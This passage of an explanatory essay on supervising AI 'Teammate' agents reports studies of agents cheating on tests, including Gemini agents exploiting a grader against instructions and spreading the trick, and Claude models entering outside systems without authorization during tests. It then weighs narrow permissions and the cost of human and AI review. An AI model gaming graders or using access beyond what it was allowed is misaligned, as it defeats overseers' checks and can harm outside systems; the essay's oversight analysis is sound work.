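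Applying Vaid's findings to Teammates is still a guess, because the work is different. Vaid studied only programming problems with a faulty test, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Much of a Teammate's work has no automatic test to cheat on. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, tried something closer to ordinary software work by putting an approved cheat in a code repository and running Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat, but none removed it either. Mawer concludes that the problem lies more in the rules for accepting work than in the code that agents can see.

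Cheating can also start without a researcher introducing it. Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures, and one agent found a way to exploit the grader. The trick spread in 27 minutes, and 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, according to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026). A quarter of the agents reported the cheating. Vaid notes that these agents had no way to stop it, which is a good reason to make sure such reports reach a person.

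The length of a Teammate's thread may also matter. In Vaid's study, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, against 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A Teammate's lasting thread is closer to the first case, and a new sub-agent is closer to the second. If a Teammate has picked up a bad shortcut, it may be better to start a new Teammate with a corrected brief than to keep arguing in the old thread.

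### Narrow permissions, and the cost of checking

A sensible reply to these findings is that an agent doesn't have to be trustworthy if it can't do much harm. Vaid's agents worked in private copies of the task with five tools, so the worst they could do was submit bad code. Similarly, a Teammate with read-only access to a sales spreadsheet can't damage it, even when running unattended.

This argument is strong for jobs like watching prices or drafting replies, but weaker for jobs that require the agent to act. A Teammate that can't change a delivery address can only ask somebody else to do it, and that person may not get to it before the van leaves at 11:00. Each permission the owner adds to save time also adds something that can go wrong, so the remaining protection has to come from review.

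Human review quickly becomes time-consuming. If 20 Teammates each finish ten pieces of work a day and each piece takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes ten hours. Checking a random tenth takes one hour, but if one piece in 200 contains a harmful action, there will be about one a day and reviewers will catch only about one every ten days. That may be acceptable for clumsy wording in a report, but not for a payment to the wrong supplier.

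Agents can produce more transcripts than people can read. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four tests in which Claude models got into outside systems without authorization. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search left out a set containing the fourth incident, which dated from January. The company found that incident only after discovering the missing transcripts in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged transcripts at one minute each.

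The wider search found no other incident as severe, so AI review can cover far more than people can. It can also be accurate, as Vaid's reviewer was. But Anthropic's first search shows that a reviewer can't catch problems in records it isn't given. The reviewer of a Teammate's work therefore needs the record of what the agent did, including the forms it submitted, as well as the finished report.

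People can then concentrate on actions that are hard to undo. In the furniture shop, a Teammate could read and draft all day but wait for a person's approval before any refund, address change or message to a new recipient. If the mailbox gets 60 emails a day, only five might need a person's decision.
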